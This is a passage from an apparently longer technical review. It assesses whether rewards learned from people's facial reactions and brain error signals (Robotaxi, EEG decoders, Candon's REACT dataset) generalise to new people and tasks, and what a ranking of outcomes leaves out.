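Another option is to make the observer's expectations more accurate. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, examined 816 statements people made about how learning agents work. People often mistook exploration for random behaviour, or assumed that an agent that kept failing wasn't learning. Hilpert and colleagues propose that the agent display a signal based on the average size of its prediction errors over the last few steps, whether good or bad. From a high signal, the observer could infer that the agent has just learned something, even if it has also just broken a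 vase. They have tested the signal in a simulated cleaning task, but haven't yet tested whether it changes what people expect.

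## Whether a learned reading of reactions works for other people and tasks

Cui and colleagues could train their reaction mapping only on people whose rewards they had set, but the mapping is useful only when what a person wants is unknown. A driverless taxi's passenger would be someone the program had no data on, sitting in a real car instead of watching a yellow bus on a grid. The passenger would also care about things that Robotaxi left out, such as how closely the car passes a cyclist.

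In the main test, the same 17 people watched the same task for the same payments. Cui and colleagues also ran one small test with new people and another with a new task, but no test with both.

### New people watching the same taxi

For the live trials, Cui and colleagues trained a single mapping on all the Robotaxi recordings and tested it on ten new people. Each person watched one episode, in which the taxi started by treating all six rankings as equally likely and acted on its belief as it learned.

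Social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic ruled out a normal laboratory study, so the researchers recruited friends and ran the trials at home. The friends were unpaid and did not drive the taxi beforehand.

Nine of the ten trials ended with a positive return (p = .0134), and in eight the taxi did significantly better than one driving at random. In seven trials, the taxi by the end gave the most probability to rankings that lead to the best behaviour, presumably the two that put the passenger first. In three, it settled on those two rankings with little uncertainty. Cui and colleagues measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is 1.79 when all six rankings are equally likely and 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two. A taxi that splits the probability between the two passenger-first rankings has identified the good event but not which collision is worse.

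A positive return is fairly weak evidence, since a single extra passenger can lift a return above zero. The seven good beliefs are stronger evidence. Random guessing among the six rankings would put the passenger first a third of the time, so it would do this in seven or more trials out of ten only about 2% of the time. The flaw in the update that lets blank looks strengthen a belief doesn't easily explain this result either, because it could just as easily strengthen a belief that ranks roadblocks or parked cars first.

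Cui and colleagues suspect that the informal setting made the results worse, because people with no money at stake have less reason to react. But it could also have improved them, since friends of the researchers might have guessed that the taxi was responding to their faces and reacted in ways meant to help it. Running the same taxi on video of someone watching something else would have shown how often it found the passengers without relevant reactions to guide it.

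Ten friends are also too few to show which people the mapping works poorly for. Cui and colleagues warn that it may work badly for groups missing from the training data, which came mostly from computer science students. They expect a shared mapping to be generally useful, but one trained on the individual user to work better. A later paper, *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025), describes models that recognize repeated robot errors from a person's reactions, but doesn't test them on anyone outside the training data.

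### Error signals from a stranger's brain

Brains also differ between people, so programs that use brain signals have the same problem. *Electroencephalography* (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp and can record the error potential, the brain's response to seeing a mistake. A program called a *decoder* estimates the probability that a stretch of the recording contains an error potential. People produce error potentials involuntarily, so the method could work for someone whose face stays blank, if they are willing to wear the electrodes.

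*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used these signals to train a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The arm's reward combined a task reward based on success and collisions with 1 − p, where p is the decoder's probability that the person saw an error.

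The signals came from twelve people whom other researchers had recorded watching a real robot do unexpected things. For each person, Kim and colleagues trained the decoder only on the other eleven. In the last third of training, the arm completed the task 39% of the time. An arm trained on the task reward alone never completed it, and one also given a hand-designed reward for staying near the ideal path completed it 54% of the time.

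*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, a follow-up from the same group, used the same twelve people's signals and multiplied the brain reward by an adjustable weight. A weight of 0.3 raised the success rate from 22% to 37%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 14%, apparently because the arm became too cautious. The best of the three weights tried in the earlier study was 0.7, so designers may have to tune the weight again for each new setup.

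In the follow-up's robustness test, the researchers trained the arm separately with each of the twelve people's signals, five times per person, at a weight of 0.3. The arm learned faster with nearly everyone's signals, but it's unclear whether this required fitting a decoder to each person. One passage describes each person's decoder as trained on the other eleven people's data, while another describes it as trained on that person's own data.

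A more serious problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm in either study. The researchers replayed the old recordings while the arm trained. The replayed signals could help only if something matched the recordings of errors to the arm's bad moves, and neither paper describes the rule for doing so. If the software replayed an "error" recording whenever the arm did something wrong, someone must already have defined what counted as wrong. These studies are therefore evidence that an arm can learn from a signal as noisy as a decoder's output, but not that a person watching the arm would produce that signal when it made mistakes.

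There is better evidence that a decoder can work on people it wasn't trained on. Wyman and Hirshfield (2026), in *ERP-XTTN*, used recordings of eleven people from a human-robot experiment, testing the decoder on each person after training it only on the other ten. It reached a *balanced accuracy* of 76.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on errors and its accuracy on everything else, so guessing scores 50%. An earlier method had reached 72.7% with 27 electrodes, while the new one used only three. The decoder uses only past signals, as a live system would have to, although this test used recordings.

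That accuracy would still produce many false alarms in a car that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the decoder is right 76.6% of the time about both errors and non-errors, and one in ten of the car's actions is an error. Of 1,000 actions, it would flag about 77 of the 100 errors and about 211 of the 900 good actions, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

Readings of blood flow in the front of the brain have transferred much less well. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, measured it in 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the character in the game *Flappy Bird*. They trained decoders to tell good performance from bad and scored them by *F1*, which balances missed cases against false alarms and would be about 0.50 for guessing. F1 averaged about 0.66 when the decoders had trained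 on other data from the same people, but only 0.49 on new people. Adjusting the decoders with a fifth of each new person's data raised it to 0.55, barely better than guessing. Santaniello and colleagues haven't yet trained an agent with these signals.

### The same people watching a robot sort cans

To test the learned reading on a new task, Cui and colleagues showed 14 of the Robotaxi participants a real robot arm sorting objects into a recycling bin. Participants earned $2 when the arm recycled a can and lost $1 when it put anything else in the bin. Each participant watched seven of eight preprogrammed runs. Every run lasted under 20 seconds and had at most one reward.

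The Robotaxi mapping outputs one of three rewards, +6, −1 or −5, and no can-sorting outcome was worth +6 or −5. Cui and colleagues therefore removed the part of the training loss that separates the three rewards and kept the part that separates good from bad. The retrained network gives each moment of video a *positivity score*.

They also changed how the scores combine. In Robotaxi, an event happens in one step, but in the sorting task people may react to the whole business of reaching for an object, lifting it and dropping it in the bin. The short Robotaxi window would miss much of that, so Cui and colleagues averaged the positivity score over each complete run, and then over everyone who had watched it:

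| Place | What the arm went for | Average positivity score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | A red bottle first, and then a can | 0.163 |
| 2nd | A Waterloo can | 0.156 |
| 3rd | A white can | 0.138 |
| 4th | A red bottle only | 0.107 |
| 5th | A brown box | 0.097 |
| 6th | A yellow can | 0.087 |
| 7th | A green box | 0.073 |
| 8th | A white box | 0.045 |

Compared with the money each run earned, this ranking has a Kendall's tau of 0.70 (p = .034). That figure fits the scores if the top three runs each earned $2 and the yellow can never reached the bin, so that its run earned nothing. In that case, 19 of the 21 pairs of runs with different earnings are in the right order. (This version of tau makes an allowance for ties, so it isn't simply the difference divided by 21.)

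Both mistakes are then among the five runs that earned nothing or lost money. The yellow can ranks below at least one run in which the robot put the wrong object in the bin. Disappointment could explain this, because someone who sees the arm go for a can expects $2 and gets nothing, while someone who sees it go for a box may already have accepted the loss of $1. Relief could similarly have contributed to the top run's rank, because the arm first went for the red bottle and then recycled a can, but the run's lead of 0.007 is too small to be strong evidence of this.

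A program that recognized the three successes and ordered the other five runs at random would average a tau of about 0.62, so the result is mainly evidence that people looked more positive when a can went into the bin. The network still transferred from a cartoon bus to a physical robot without any information about cans. But the ranking pools people who were all paid for the same outcomes and whose faces the network had already trained on, so it doesn't show that the program could learn one new person's rubbish-sorting preferences from their face.

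### What a ranking leaves out

Even a perfect ranking of the objects may not be enough to choose a route. In Robotaxi, the program already has the three values and only has to match them to the objects, but in most other tasks nobody would supply the values.

Suppose a passenger is two steps away, with a roadblock in between, and the only clear route takes ten steps. Anna and Ben both value the passenger at 6 and a parked car at −5, but Anna values hitting a roadblock at −1 and Ben at −3. They have the same ranking. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes are worth:

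| Observer | Through the roadblock | Around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| Ben | 2.57 | 3.59 |

Anna's taxi should drive through the roadblock and Ben's should go around. A program given only the ranking cannot choose between the routes.

It also can't settle trade-offs between collisions. If the taxi must hit either two roadblocks or one parked car, Anna would choose the roadblocks because she would lose 2 points instead of 5, and Ben would choose the parked car because he would lose 5 points instead of 6. Asking them to compare the two outcomes would reveal this difference, but their frowns probably wouldn't.

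The positivity scores for the sorting robot have a related limitation. They rank the runs but include no threshold between good and bad. A robot using them to decide whether to pick up the brown box would also need to know whether picking it up is better than leaving everything on the table.

A ranking covers only the events on its list. If a passenger winces because their taxi passes too close to a cyclist, a program that tracks only pickups and collisions can either ignore the wince or, worse, attribute it to a pickup that happened around the same time. The designers could add close passes to the list, but they would have to think of them in advance, the same difficulty that made hand-written rewards unreliable.

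Long-term consequences are harder still, and Cui and colleagues point out that Robotaxi has hardly any. Hitting a roadblock doesn't damage the taxi, and a new passenger always appears. Suppose instead that the taxi had a battery, skipped charging to pick up two more passengers, and then stranded a third on a motorway. An observer might smile at both pickups and frown only when the car stopped, long after the decision not to charge.

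Learning a reward function can help here more than learning directly which actions people like. If the program has learned that stranding a passenger is very bad, and has a good model of how the battery drains, it can infer that it should charge first. But it can only learn that stranding is bad if someone sees it happen and reacts, and a passenger today won't react to brake wear that causes a failure a year later.

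### Larger collections of reactions

Everyone in the Robotaxi recordings had the same financial interest, so we can't tell from them whether a mapping would detect that Anna and Ben want different things. To test that, researchers need reactions from people who want different outcomes.

In an online study in Candon's dissertation, 194 people played two games of *Space Invaders* with a computer-controlled teammate. In one game, the teammate helped early, coming over while there were still enemies on its own side of the screen. In the other, it helped late, after clearing its own side. Afterwards, 60% of the players preferred the late help, 26% preferred the early help, and 14% had no preference.

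Candon predicted each player's preference with classifiers trained on the other 193 players' data. Using questionnaire answers alone, one of the best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for always guessing the most common answer. Adding measurements of the player's face, head and gaze raised the score to 0.56, and adding what happened in the game raised it to 0.60. With another type of classifier, the face, head and gaze measurements made the predictions worse. The questionnaire had already asked players how much they liked the teammate's behaviour, so their reactions added modestly to what they had openly reported.

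The game data probably helped because players also react to what happens to them in the game. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a player who looked confused and upset after an alien hit their spaceship for the first time. The expression looked like a reaction to a mistake by the teammate, and a mapping like Robotaxi's, which has no information about the game, could easily treat it as one.

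Candon and her colleagues at Yale have also released REACT, a database of the two sets of recordings in which Candon saw expressions fade. The *Space Invaders* set has about 864 minutes of 72 people playing with a small humanoid robot called Nao. The photography set has about 160 minutes of 40 people sitting for a robot called Shutter, which told jokes, changed its pose and took six pictures of each person. By comparison, the Robotaxi data came from 17 observers and a single game.

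REACT also contains people's own judgments of the robots. The Nao players could press keys to tell the robot how it was doing, and Shutter's subjects rated its actions. Researchers can therefore compare people's facial expressions with their judgments, without assuming that a payment determined their feelings.

These labels also have weaknesses. Players concentrating on the game didn't press the keys very often, Candon told AIhub, so many reactions are unlabelled. The researchers had also asked the players to give feedback to help the robot improve, which may have made their facial expressions less spontaneous than those of the Robotaxi observers. A key press for good or bad behaviour gives no more information about the size of a reward than a ranking does.

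Candon cautions that it is unclear how well models built on these two tasks would work elsewhere. The database allows a harder test, though. Researchers could train a mapping on the people playing with Nao and test it on the people posing for Shutter, which would change the people, the robot and the task at once.
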